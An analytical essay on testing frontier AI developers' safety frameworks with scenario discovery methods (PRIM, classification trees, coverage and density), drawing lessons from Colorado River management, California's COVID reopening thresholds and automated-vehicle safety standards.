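Security may also have to be ready before the model reaches the danger level, because thieves can improve what they steal. If they can add half a doubling of capability, and capability doubles every six months, the developer has nine months instead of twelve to finish security work that takes nine months. Some thieves may be able to get past any developer's defenses. Anthropic's announcement quotes a RAND report that describes its own highest security level, designed to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible."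 No practical pause would be long enough to stop such attackers, so an analyst should run futures with and without a successful theft and report them separately.

Cooperation could reduce the threat of theft a little. Under Anthropic's industry recommendations, developers in a credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as potential thieves. A shared limit would then make security cheaper as well as allow longer pauses.

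Rivals may also publish their weights. OpenAI warns that dangerous capabilities will not stay with a few leading companies. If a rival that publishes its weights is 1.5 doublings behind and the doubling time is 3.6 months, anyone can have the dangerous capability 5.4 months after the leading developer reaches it. Nobody can recall published weights, and no trigger in the leading developer's framework can prevent a rival from releasing them. The framework can still keep the leading developer's own, more capable models from making matters worse. The program should therefore count unsafe use of the developer's models separately from unsafe use anywhere, because a pause can reduce the first while barely changing the second.

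Modeling government intervention requires at least three parameters: when it begins, which companies it covers and how long it can make them wait. Amodei considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable. He prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power because companies could shorten a pause by building safer models. He suggests that a new law could let a federal center for AI standards decide when a pause is justified. Such a law would make pauses mandatory instead of voluntary, though a rival abroad could continue training.

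The timing of government intervention should depend on events in the run. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models crossed its thresholds, but it reports that they prioritized competitiveness and growth. Some runs should therefore have no intervention, and others should have one only after the first failure has caused an incident. Governments can also press a developer to release a model it would rather hold back, so a test in which they intervene only on the side of caution will overstate how well the framework works.

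## Scenario discovery: how the failing futures are described

Once a program includes the developer's decisions, the developer's rivals and the government, an analyst can run it thousands of times. Each run represents one possible future and adds a row to a table, listing the value of every uncertain factor and whether the framework passed or failed. Scenario discovery searches the table for a short rule, based on a few factors, that picks out most of the failures and few passes.

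Researchers at RAND developed scenario discovery in the early 2000s. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) explains that the technique reverses the usual order of scenario planning, with the analyst starting from the outcomes and working back to the conditions that produce them. A rule describes these conditions, usually as limits such as "the doubling time is below one value and the measurement gap is above another." Two such limits mark out a rectangle on a graph, and more limits mark out the equivalent in more dimensions, so analysts call a failure region a box.

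The best-known example of scenario discovery is the biofuel study that Ben Bryant and Robert Lempert used to introduce the method in 2010. They later shared their data, and other researchers have used it to test new methods. The policy they studied was a goal for the United States to get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) lists the nine uncertain factors, which include the cost of making biofuel, the supply of cheap biomass (plant material) and how strongly drivers respond to higher prices. Bryant and Lempert ran an existing economic model 882 times. The policy was unacceptably expensive in 89 of those runs, which are the failures that a rule has to describe.

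### Coverage, density and ease of interpretation

An analyst judges a region by two fractions:

coverage = failing runs in the region / all failing runs

density = failing runs in the region / all runs in the region

Coverage is the share of all failing runs that match the rule, and density is the share of runs matching the rule that fail. Machine learning researchers call the same quantities recall and precision. Both depend on the ranges the analyst sampled, so neither density nor the overall share of failing runs is a probability of failure.

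The third criterion, ease of interpretation, has no agreed formula. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, treats it as decreasing with the number of regions and limits. Other measures include the depth of a decision tree. Ter Horst and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from the scenario planning literature that there should be no more than three or four regions, each defined by two or three factors.

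The biofuel data show how the criteria conflict. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the free software package EMA Workbench, works through a single search of these data. The table gives four regions from that search.

| Region | Limits | Runs inside | Failing runs inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the runs | 0 | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| Simplified choice | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
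| Original choice | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| End of the search | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |

Enlarging a region brings in more failures but also more passing runs. Adding limits can make the region fit the failures more closely, but it makes the rule harder to remember. Bryant concludes that no formula can settle the trade-off for every purpose, so the software should offer the analyst a range of good candidates.

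Whether to favor density or coverage depends on what the rule is for. A company that would stop an expensive training run whenever it entered the region would want high density, to avoid stopping unnecessarily. Someone checking whether a safety framework has a serious weakness should care more about coverage, because nobody will prepare for failures outside the region.

### How PRIM finds a region

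Most analysts find their regions with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher (1999) introduced in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* to find conditions under which a quantity is unusually high, in any kind of data. For scenario discovery, the quantity is 1 for a failing run and 0 for a passing one, so its average in a region is the density.

1. Start with a box that contains every run. In the biofuel data its density is 89/882, or 10.1 percent.
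2. For each factor, try removing a thin slice of runs from the bottom of its range and, separately, from the top. With nine factors there are 18 possible trims. At a slice size of 10 percent, each one removes about 88 runs.
3. Calculate the density of what would remain after each trim, and keep the best. If none of the 88 runs in a slice had failed, removing it would raise the density to 89/794, or 11.2 percent.
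4. Repeat from step 2 on the smaller box, until the box contains some minimum share of the runs, often 5 percent.
5. Try adding thin slices back, in case an early trim cut too far, and keep any that do not lower the density.
6. Show the analyst the coverage and density of every box along the way. The analyst picks one.
7. Remove the runs in the chosen box from the data and search the rest for a second region.

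The method is called "patient" because it removes only a thin slice of the data at a time. Trimming 10 percent of the remaining runs at each step takes about 28 trims to get down to 5 percent of the original runs, and trimming 5 percent takes about 58, so a poor trim matters less and later ones can compensate. A method that halved the data each time would get there in four or five cuts, leaving few chances to correct an early mistake.

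Step 3 needs a correction when some factors are categorical, because PRIM can only remove whole categories of such a factor. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs fail, and one factor records whether a rival publishes its model's weights. Removing the 500 runs in which the rival does not publish might leave 140 failures among 500 runs, a density of 28 percent. Trimming 50 passing runs from the end of another factor raises the density only to 21 percent. The basic rule therefore makes the first cut and loses 60 failures. Friedman and Fisher suggested dividing the gain in density by the number of runs removed. This gives 0.016 percentage points per run for the large cut and 0.021 for the small one, so the corrected rule makes the small cut.

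Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compared the two rules on three sets of data. On the biofuel runs, where every factor is continuous, the two rules gave the same results for nearly the whole search. On 20,000 runs of a model of Europe's energy system, with 46 factors of mixed kinds, the corrected rule had higher coverage and density. It is now the default in the EMA Workbench, and Ter Horst and colleagues say it is one of the few improvements to scenario discovery that have been widely adopted. An analyst testing a safety framework should use the corrected rule, because such frameworks have many yes-or-no factors, such as whether a developer goes ahead without safeguards.

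### Checking the limits

Bryant and Lempert chose a box with four limits. The tutorial checks each of them in two ways.

| Factor | Range tried | Limit in the box | Quasi-p-value | Found again in resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of transport demand to price (elasticity) | −0.8 to −0.2 | Above −0.42 | About 10⁻¹⁶ | 100% |
| Price of fallback biomass | $90 to $200 per ton | Above $150 | About 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 100% |
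| Supply of cheap biomass | 450 to 1,000 million tons | Below 756 million | About 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% |
| Cost of producing biofuel | $67 to $134 per unit | Above $73 | 0.157 | 90% |

The first three limits make sense together. The policy is too expensive when cheap biomass is scarce, the alternative is costly, and people keep driving despite higher prices. An elasticity above −0.42 means that a 10 percent rise in price reduces demand by less than 4.2 percent. The fourth limit excludes only the cheapest 8 percent of the range of production costs, so it may have arisen by chance.

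The quasi-p-value estimates the chance that a limit would look this useful by luck. Without the limit on production cost, 68 of the 95 runs in the box fail, or 71.6 percent. If the limit made no difference, each of the 87 runs inside the four-limit box would also have a 71.6 percent chance of failing. The chance of 67 or more failures would then be about 0.157, so the limit is not significant at any usual threshold. The value is called "quasi" because an ordinary p-value assumes that the hypothesis was chosen before looking at the data. PRIM uses the data to choose the best of many trims, so a lucky limit is more likely than the figure implies.

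Resampling tests whether the search keeps finding the same factors. The software repeats the search on ten random samples of the runs and counts how often each factor appears in a box of similar coverage or density. Production cost appeared in nine of the ten. The yield of the biofuel process and the electricity it generates as a by-product appeared in two each, and the other three factors appeared in none.

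The two checks therefore disagree about production cost. The samples all come from the same 882 runs, so a chance pattern in those runs can reappear in most of the samples. Production cost might also have a real effect that is too small to show up in 87 runs. The tutorial drops the limit on production cost, which simplifies the rule and makes little practical difference. Without the limit, the rule covers one more failing run and seven more passing ones, so coverage rises slightly to 76 percent and density falls to 72 percent.

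It then looks for a second region among the remaining 787 runs, 21 of which are failures. The densest box contains 17 of them along with 31 passing runs, a density of 35 percent. The analyst had required at least 80 percent, so the software reports no second region. (The tutorial describes this minimum as one for coverage, but the documentation of the EMA Workbench defines it as a minimum density.)

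Almost a quarter of the failures therefore still have no description. That may be acceptable for an energy policy, but for a safety framework, an analyst could read the 21 remaining failures one by one and trace each to its cause, as Bankes recommends for single runs.

### Classification trees on the same data

A classification tree, often called CART after the standard algorithm for building one, divides up all the runs instead of searching for one region. It splits the runs in two at the factor value that best separates failures from passes, then splits each part the same way until further splits would make the parts too small. Each final part, called a leaf, is a box.

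The algorithm can use Gini impurity to choose a split. If a share p of the runs in a group fail, the impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is zero when all the runs have the same result and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half of them fail. For all 882 biofuel runs it is 0.18. Splitting at an elasticity of −0.32 puts 64 of the 89 failures in a group of 173 runs and lowers the average impurity to 0.15.

In the tutorial, the tree has eight leaves. The best one contains runs with an elasticity above −0.32 and a fallback price above $148. Its coverage is 61 percent and its density is 64 percent, both lower than for PRIM's three-limit box. Adding the next best leaf raises coverage to 83 percent but lowers density to 57 percent.

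The tree never uses the supply of cheap biomass, although PRIM's limit on that factor was highly significant. The analyst had set a minimum leaf size of 5 percent of the data, or about 44 runs. The best leaf contains 84 runs, so it was too small to split again on a third factor.

Trees have the advantage of also describing where a policy works, which matters for safety. Two of the leaves cover all the runs with an elasticity below −0.44, and only one of the 528 runs in those leaves fails. PRIM would need a separate search for passing runs to find this. An analyst who wants to tell a developer under what conditions its framework is dependable could reasonably run a tree first.

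### Failures that do not fit in a box

Both methods cut parallel to the axes, so they work badly if the edge of the failure region is diagonal or curved. In the example safety framework, the safeguards are late when (2 − G) × D is less than nine months, and that boundary is a curve on a graph of the measurement gap G against the doubling time D. A box must either leave out some of the failures along the curve or include some successes.

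Ter Horst and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy. They drew shapes with known edges, scattered 10,000 points over each, and blurred the boundaries slightly, since real models rarely produce sharp ones. The shapes included a rectangle tilted by 45 degrees and a barbell, two circles joined by a bar. They compared PRIM with an ordinary classification tree and HHCART(D), a tree that can make slanted cuts.

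| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | Ordinary tree | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tilted rectangle | Tree with slanted cuts | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | Ordinary tree | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | Tree with slanted cuts | 1 | 88% | 79% |

The tree with slanted cuts gained little, even on a shape that seemed to suit it. It picks each cut for its immediate benefit from a limited set of directions, so it never found the four lines that form the rectangle. Its rules are also hard to explain because each one requires a weighted sum of several factors to stay below a threshold. Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the best choice. But they compared the methods on two shapes in two dimensions and selected the PRIM boxes by hand to give a good balance, so the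 result is less certain for problems with dozens of factors.

An older remedy, PCA-PRIM, uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the points are most spread out, rotates the data to align with them, and then searches for boxes along the new axes. One rotation is enough for a tilted rectangle but not for a shape whose edges point in many directions. The method also handles categorical variables poorly.

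An analyst can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the search a better factor. If the program records the warning window, W, in each future, the curve in the example becomes a single limit, W below nine months. This works only when someone already understands how the factors combine, and the analyst must then translate the limit back into doubling times and measurement gaps to compare it with evidence.

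Steinmann (2018), in *Behavior-Based Scenario Discovery*, notes that current algorithms perform poorly when the inputs interact or depend on each other. Suppose that dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity tend to arrive together, and that only the cybersecurity date affects whether the framework fails. Trimming late biology dates would raise the density almost as much as trimming late cybersecurity dates, so PRIM might report the biology date instead. Resampling can reveal this if the two factors keep replacing each other across resamples. It is better to search on the independent quantities that generate the correlation than on the arrival dates. In the model of several capabilities described earlier, these quantities are the shared doubling time and each domain's distance to the danger level.

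### Too few runs and missed regions

PRIM can also go wrong because it judges each trim on a small slice of data. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) shows that if a share μ of the futures in a slice truly fail and the slice contains n runs, the observed share has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/n, and n shrinks with every trim. In the biofuel data, the first slice contains 88 runs, but after twenty trims a slice contains only about 11. If half the futures in each slice fail, the typical error grows from 5 percentage points to 15. The factors that enter last, like production cost, are therefore the most likely to be there by luck.

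Arzamasov's remedy is to train a fast statistical model, a random forest, on a limited number of simulation runs. The forest then predicts pass or fail for a large number of new futures, and PRIM searches those. In tests on simulations of an electrical grid and 32 mathematical functions, this reduced the number of simulation runs needed by 75 percent on average. The method is most valuable when each run takes hours. A program built on the simple timing rules for a safety framework would take a fraction of a second per run, so running it more often is easier and avoids any mistakes the forest might make.

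Even a large number of evenly spread runs can miss a small region, as the earlier example with three factors showed. *A dependent sampling approach to Scenario Discovery* (van Droffelaar, 2020) uses the results of earlier runs to steer later ones toward the failures. The sampler moves through the space of futures in steps and tends to stay where failures are common. The analyst then compares the sampled values of each factor with an even spread, and factors whose values have bunched together help to define the failure region. The sampler can settle in one region and never reach another. In a test with 50 factors and two separate failure regions, a sampler that followed a single path found only one of them, because its steps were too short to cross the gap. Running several paths from different starting points reduces this risk.

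PRIM can also get stuck, because it always takes the best next trim and so can follow a path that looks good at first but ends at a mediocre box. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, apply PRIM many times, each time to a random sample of the runs and a random selection of factors, and keep the boxes that no other box beats on both coverage and density. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) replaces trimming with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate boxes to improve coverage, density and simplicity at the same time. It rejects boxes with limits that fail the quasi-p-value test. On the biofuel data, the algorithm does slightly better than PRIM but needs far more computation. Such small gains suggest that, for data like these, the choice of algorithm affects the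 answer less than the analyst's decisions before the search.

### What counts as a failure

The most important of those decisions is where to put the line between pass and fail. In the biofuel study, the analysts had to choose the cost above which a future counted as a failure. A lower limit would have produced more than 89 failures and probably a different box. Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024) observe in *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering* that analysts commonly apply a threshold to the last value of one output, although runs usually produce several outputs that change over time.

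Steinmann's thesis shows how much can depend on the choice of summary measure. In one simulated run a quantity stays constant, and in another it swings up and down around the same level. The two runs have the same average but different maximums, and whether their values differ on a particular date depends on the date.

For a safety framework, the line that defines a failing future is less arbitrary than a cost limit, because a joint failure either happens or does not. But the analyst still has to decide whether a joint failure that lasts a single day counts. The analyst can repeat the search with minimum durations of one day, one month and three months. If the same factors come up each time, the choice of threshold makes little difference. If the factors change, the analyst should report all the results.

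A single pass/fail line can also group different kinds of failure together. A late alarm and a developer that ignores its alarm both lead to joint failure, but better tests would help only with the first. If PRIM searches for both at once, it may find a box that describes neither very well. The simplest remedy is to label each kind of failure and search for it separately. Uncertain Futures, an online guide to planning methods, recommends something similar for studies with several measures of success, so that analysts do not have to merge them into one score.

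Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compared three ways of describing several classes of outcome, using 286 runs of a model of the world economy. Earlier researchers had sorted the runs into five classes of interest plus a remainder. Separate PRIM searches produced a short description of every class, though one box captured only 13 of the 28 runs in its class. A version of PRIM that used Gini impurity to handle all the classes at once described only two of them well, and a classification tree gave useful descriptions of three. Separate searches can produce overlapping boxes, which makes it unclear what to expect in the shared area. That did not happen here, but the researchers still advise using all three methods and combining the results.

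Separate searches require the analyst to know the kinds of failure in advance. Behavior-based discovery, which Steinmann proposes, lets the data suggest them:

1. Sample many futures and record how an outcome changes over time in each.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to group the runs whose curves have similar shapes, with statistical measures to suggest how many groups there are.
3. Search for a region of inputs that produces each group.

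Steinmann first tried this on models of an insect population and an oscillating chemical reaction, for which mathematicians can calculate the boundaries between kinds of behavior. The method recovered those boundaries reasonably well without using the equations. On a much more complex model of the shale gas market, it could not recover the boundaries but still found regions that predicted different kinds of behavior. The 2024 paper extends the method to several outcomes at once, using an invented protest movement that might turn violent.

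Clustering a safety framework's failing futures might separate brief exposures that end as soon as an alarm sounds from long ones that continue because the developer is racing a rival. It might also reveal a pattern nobody had thought to label, such as short lapses at each new threshold.

Clustering still involves subjective judgment, although Steinmann argues that it removes it. The analyst chooses the outcome to follow, the definition of similarity and the number of groups. Two runs with almost identical curves can also fall on opposite sides of a threshold that a regulator cares about. It therefore seems better to use the pass mark to decide which futures count as joint failures, and then use clustering to sort them.

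### Do decision makers find the results useful?

A region with excellent coverage and density can still be useless to the people who have to act on it. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) investigated this with two experiments and a set of interviews.

The experiments concerned rotation, the remedy for diagonal regions. A rotated box can be more accurate and need fewer limits, but each limit then applies to a mixture of factors. Participants preferred the more accurate and simpler rotated boxes, but mainly when the factors in the mixture were conceptually similar. Two costs would presumably combine well, unlike a cost and a population growth rate. By this standard, the warning window is a good mixture for a safety framework because it is measured in months, which a manager can compare with a construction schedule.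 A weighted sum of doubling time and a developer's willingness to pause would be much harder to use, even if it fitted the failures better.

The interviews compared simulated scenarios with scenarios written in the traditional way. The experts found the written scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought the simulated ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and choosing between options. A developer could therefore use written scenarios to decide which dangers to include in its program, and use failure regions to compare versions of its framework.

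This evidence covers what people prefer and say is useful, which may differ from what improves their decisions. Lempert, who helped invent scenario discovery, also co-wrote the study with three others. But the result on rotation is hard to attribute to enthusiasm for the technique, because it counts against the more sophisticated version of the method, at least where that version mixes unlike factors.

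## How threshold policies in other fields fared

Planners have tested trigger rules for rivers, epidemics and automated cars in many simulated futures. In some cases, enough time has passed to compare the simulations with what people later did.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and part of Mexico. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet of water a year among the states, and a 1944 treaty promises Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot.) The river carries less than that. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) puts its average natural flow since 1906 at 14.6 million acre-feet a year at Lees Ferry, the usual measuring point. The Bureau, the federal agency that runs the river's main dams, relies on two reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, to get through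 dry years.

In 2010 the Bureau and the seven states began studying whether the river could meet its obligations until 2060, and later adopted robust decision making for the central part of the study. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes that study and a follow-up by co-author Evan Bloom. The analysts combined river flow sequences from historical records, ancient climate records and climate models with six scenarios for demand and two for how the system would operate, which gave 23,508 futures. They ran each one month by month through the Bureau's planning model, which covers 12 reservoirs. A future failed if Lake Mead fell below an elevation of 1,000 feet, or if the upper states sent less than 7.5 million acre-feet a year downstream over any ten-year period.

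Under the existing rules, the system failed in many futures. Scenario discovery described the Lake Mead failures with two limits, a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet and an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. The analysts also varied demand, but it does not appear in the description. Lempert (2018) points out that both limits concern the climate. All the climate-model futures were at least 2°F warmer than the past, and in them the system could fail even with slightly more rain and snow than the historical average.

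The analysts then tested rules that respond to such conditions. Once a year, a simulated manager checks the levels of both reservoirs and the river's flow over the previous five years. If the readings fall below set thresholds, the manager starts the next project on a list ranked by cost-effectiveness, which includes conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination.

Bloom varied the thresholds and found that setting the triggers to go off earlier led to fewer failing futures but a wider range of possible costs. No setting did well in every future. The triggered plans still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, partly because the triggers were simple and partly because past flows are a poor guide to future ones. But they were more balanced than the two plans without triggers: keeping the current management, which did badly in dry futures, and building everything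 at once, which did badly in wet ones.

Bloom also simulated how quickly a planner would recognize a change in the river's flow. In one example, the planner starts in 2012 with a 50 percent belief in declining flows, 25 percent in severely declining flows and 25 percent in neither. The river's flow stays near its average until 2020 and then falls severely. By 2040 the planner has ruled out "neither" but is still not fully convinced that the decline is severe. Bloom therefore proposed decision points that combine measurements with beliefs. In his example, the basin finds 2.1 million acre-feet a year in new supplies or savings by 2030. If the evidence then points to a severe decline, the basin needs more than 3.6 million in the following decade. Reaching such a point would prompt a formal review, not an automatic response.

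The states and the Bureau then developed the projects with the least regret. But the 2007 rules for operating the two reservoirs stayed in force, with additions, until 2026, and conditions on the river were much like those in the failure region. Its flow averaged 12.4 million acre-feet from 2000 to 2024, which implies at least one eight-year stretch averaging below 13 million. In July 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) found the 2007 rules "not robust enough," despite almost continuous emergency measures in recent years.

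After four years of talks, the seven states had not agreed on long-term replacements. The government had wanted new rules that would last about 20 years, but settled for a ten-year framework that sets limits for a series of shorter-lived rules. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced the first of these shorter-lived rules on August 21, shortly after both reservoirs reached record lows. By December, the preface to the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) said the system for adapting the rules had collapsed and court cases had replaced negotiation.

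The analysts had identified the right danger 14 years earlier, but the basin had no agreement about who would give up water. A safety framework whose safeguards depend on what rivals do could have the same problem, because a simulation can show all the companies that they need a shared limit without making any of them accept its share of the burden.

A water agency that could act alone did better. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California wrote a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND later ran the plan through 200 futures, and in about 120 of them the plan cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. Costs were high only when three things happened together: precipitation fell by 10 percent or more, a smaller share of it reached the aquifers, and climate change hurt imported supplies more than expected.

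RAND then kept the plan's early steps the same but added a rule that every five years the agency would compare projected supply with demand and take corrective action if the gap had grown too large. The rule alone cut the number of failing futures from about 120 to about 30. The agency adopted it along with more water recycling and storage, which brought the number down to 25. Doing everything on the list would have removed almost all the failures, but it was the hardest option to carry out. Like the agency with its plan, an AI developer can revise its own tests, triggers and security work without anyone else's consent.

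Water planners have a longer record and more time to learn than AI developers do. For its 2026 analysis, the Bureau built 400 flow sequences from measurements since 1906, tree-ring evidence of a sixteenth-century drought, and climate models. METR's record of AI time horizons begins in 2019. The simulated river manager gets a reading every year for almost five decades, while a developer with 7.2 months of warning and tests every three months gets two or three readings.

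The Bureau had more than a century of data, but it also considered futures drier than the past. For dry spells lasting 2 to 20 years, at least half of its 400 sequences contain a worse one than any since 1906. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports that some experts still found the flow estimates too optimistic. Before drawing its sample from one collection of 5,600 sequences, the Bureau also used a published numerical rule to remove 996 that were implausibly wet. Anyone testing a safety framework could do the same, which would prevent analysts from deleting inconvenient scenarios after seeing the results.

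### California's reopening thresholds

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states tied their restrictions to the number of infections. California kept a county in its strictest tier until it met a set of conditions, including fewer than 7 new cases a day per 100,000 people. In *Reopening California* (2021), Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues tested 78 rules of this kind.

Their model has six levels of restriction, from none to an order for everyone except essential workers to stay at home. The level depends on how many people are infected and on a number they call the level of caution:

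restriction level = 1 + caution × infected people per 1,000, up to a maximum of 6

If infections last 14 days, California's threshold of 7 new cases a day per 100,000 people means about one infected person per 1,000. A rule with a caution of about 5 would reach its strictest level at that point. The study used 6 as its baseline. Some rules kept caution constant, some lowered it on a fixed date, and others lowered it gradually as more people were vaccinated. All of them ended restrictions once vaccination reached a set level.

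The researchers found 100 sets of values for the better-understood factors that reproduced California's deaths in 2020. They combined these with 200 sets for the deeply uncertain factors, such as how well vaccines prevent transmission, how long immunity lasts, how contagious new variants are, and how much more people mix once they are vaccinated. This produced 20,000 futures, and testing 78 rules in each one took 1.56 million runs.

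Like the carbon tax study, this study measures regret, separately for deaths and for days under restrictions, and it sets no pass mark. The table gives each rule's 75th-percentile regret, meaning that the rule's regret was no higher than this in three-quarters of futures.

| Caution at the start | Later change | Regret in deaths per 100,000 | Regret in days of restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | None | 0 | 252 |
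| 6 (baseline) | None | 12 | 238 |
| 0.5 | None | 93 | 73 |
| 24 | Falls to 2.4 on July 4, 2021 | 9 | 213 |
| 24 | Falls as vaccination spreads | 10 | 222 |
| 6 | Falls to 3 on March 10, 2021 | 24 | 211 |

The rule that starts at 24 and drops sharply in July beats the baseline on both measures. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues found that other rules also beat every constant rule on both measures, except the strictest and the most relaxed. Choosing a different percentile changed the rankings but not this conclusion. Timing mattered, however, because starting at the baseline and halving caution in March doubled the regret in deaths and saved only 27 days.

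Fixed thresholds did badly because they used case counts as a proxy for harm, and the relation between the two changed. The most vulnerable people got vaccinated first, so the same number of infections came to cause fewer deaths. A fixed threshold was therefore too loose at the beginning, too strict at the end, or both.

California did change its plan in this direction. It imposed regional stay-at-home orders from December 2020 through January 2021 and tied its thresholds to vaccination in March. Both changes came months before the paper appeared that October, so the study supports them but didn't cause them. The researchers ranked the rules but didn't search for the futures in which each one does worst.

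Test scores for AI models are also a stand-in for harm, and the link between the two could change in either direction. The same cyber ability becomes less dangerous if defenders repair most of the flaws that a model could exploit, but a previously safe score becomes unsafe if better software around the model or new training lets people get more out of it. A clause that loosens a trigger over time should therefore depend on a measured change in the danger, as the vaccination rules do. The July date worked in the simulation because vaccination was coming. Without an equivalent of the vaccine, a strict initial trigger would have to stay in place indefinitely.

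Mistakes can also be harder to reverse in AI than in epidemics. Officials who reopen too early see cases rise within weeks and can close again, although people die in the meantime, whereas a developer cannot recall stolen weights. This is a reason to require stronger evidence for loosening a trigger than for tightening one. OpenAI tightened on limited evidence when it restricted Astra on a suspicion. For loosening, *Exit strategies from lockdowns due to COVID-19*, a review of published research, recommends easing restrictions only after cases have fallen for at least two weeks. About three-quarters of the studies it covers were modeling exercises, so this is modest support.

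The California model left out two kinds of human behavior. First, people who see infections rising stay home without being told to. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues say that including this might even have dominated the results. Companies' reactions to a strict trigger could matter as much in a model of AI. Second, officials may not follow their own rule, but the model assumes they always do. In April 2020, according to *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery*, California's governor set out six factors for easing the lockdown, but the state then reopened while infections were rising. The study gives fading public support as one possible reason. The governor later faced protests and the threat of a recall.

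### How safe automated cars should be before release

Regulators have to decide how high to set the minimum safety threshold for automated cars. Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) documents a model for comparing possible thresholds, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarizes their findings from it.

*The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report, compared releasing automated cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. It measured road deaths over time under both policies in 500 futures, which varied in how quickly people switch to automated cars, how fast the cars improve, how much more people drive, and whether ordinary cars also become safer.

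In one illustration, automated cars that are 10 percent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators require near-perfect cars, sales begin in 2040, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release also saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 modeled futures, and waiting saved more in the long term in none of them. This is mainly because automated cars learn from driving, so they improve faster once they are on the road.

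The study found no failure region for early release, because early release never lost in the long run. Such a one-sided result makes it important to ask what the model left out. Kalra herself pointed out one omission, the possibility that a crash caused by even a fairly safe automated car could set off a backlash that halts the industry. She thought this might lead to the most deaths of all, and concluded that the right threshold probably lies between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

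Kalra and Groves had no official threshold to revise. Federal guidelines were voluntary at the time, and Congress was still debating what to require. They also acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety. *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that there was no standard way even to define safety.

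A rough calculation shows that a low safety threshold takes much more driving to test than a high one. Suppose a car is 10 percent safer than human drivers, and a regulator wants no more than a 5 percent chance of being misled by luck. If human drivers would cause N deaths over a certain distance, the car should cause about 0.9N, and the difference stands out from chance only when 0.1N exceeds about 1.6 × √N. That requires N to be about 270, the number of deaths on all American roads in almost three days. For a car that is 90 percent safer, N needs to be only about 3, the number in less than an hour. Counting injuries, which are more common, would give an answer sooner, but a 10 percent threshold would still need about 80 times as much driving as a 90 percent one.

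Similarly, if an AI trigger is close to the danger level, the developer needs very accurate tests to tell the two apart.

The conclusion that early release is better transfers poorly to AI models. Human drivers killed more than 37,000 people on US roads in 2016, so a self-driving car that is slightly safer than a human driver saves lives as soon as it replaces one. Releasing a model that can coach a weapon-maker would not reduce any comparable death toll. Crashes also happen one at a time, and engineers can learn from each, but a developer cannot plan to learn from a series of catastrophes. The study does support counting the harm caused by delay, which is real for medical or defensive uses of AI.

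### How far these cases bear on AI

A skeptic could argue that we can learn little about AI from these studies, whatever their results. Hydrologists have tested their models against more than a century of measurements, and epidemiologists can calibrate theirs to deaths. A simulation of a safety framework would rely on a few years of benchmark scores and on guesses about what executives will do. Good results in other fields may only mean that the method works where analysts already understand the system.

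The studies also provide weaker evidence of success than the objection assumes. The Inland Empire agency is the only organization among them that clearly redesigned its rule because of such a test, and the drop from 120 failures to 25 was simulated in RAND's model, not observed in practice. RAND researchers, who developed the method, also led or co-led all of the studies. The Bureau of Reclamation's decision to use the same approach for its 2026 rules is more independent evidence that planners find it useful, but its use there has coincided with record-low reservoirs and no agreement among the states.

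A better reason to take these cases seriously is that their triggers had problems that have little to do with water, viruses or cars. On the Colorado, evidence built up slowly and new supplies took years to develop, so a rule could react correctly and still be late. This is the same comparison as between the warning window and E + S. Regulators of automated cars had no agreed way to measure whether a threshold had been met. California's officials, like Anthropic later, found their own criteria hard to keep when doing so became burdensome. The reopening and the failed river negotiations are real events, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on the accuracy of any simulation.

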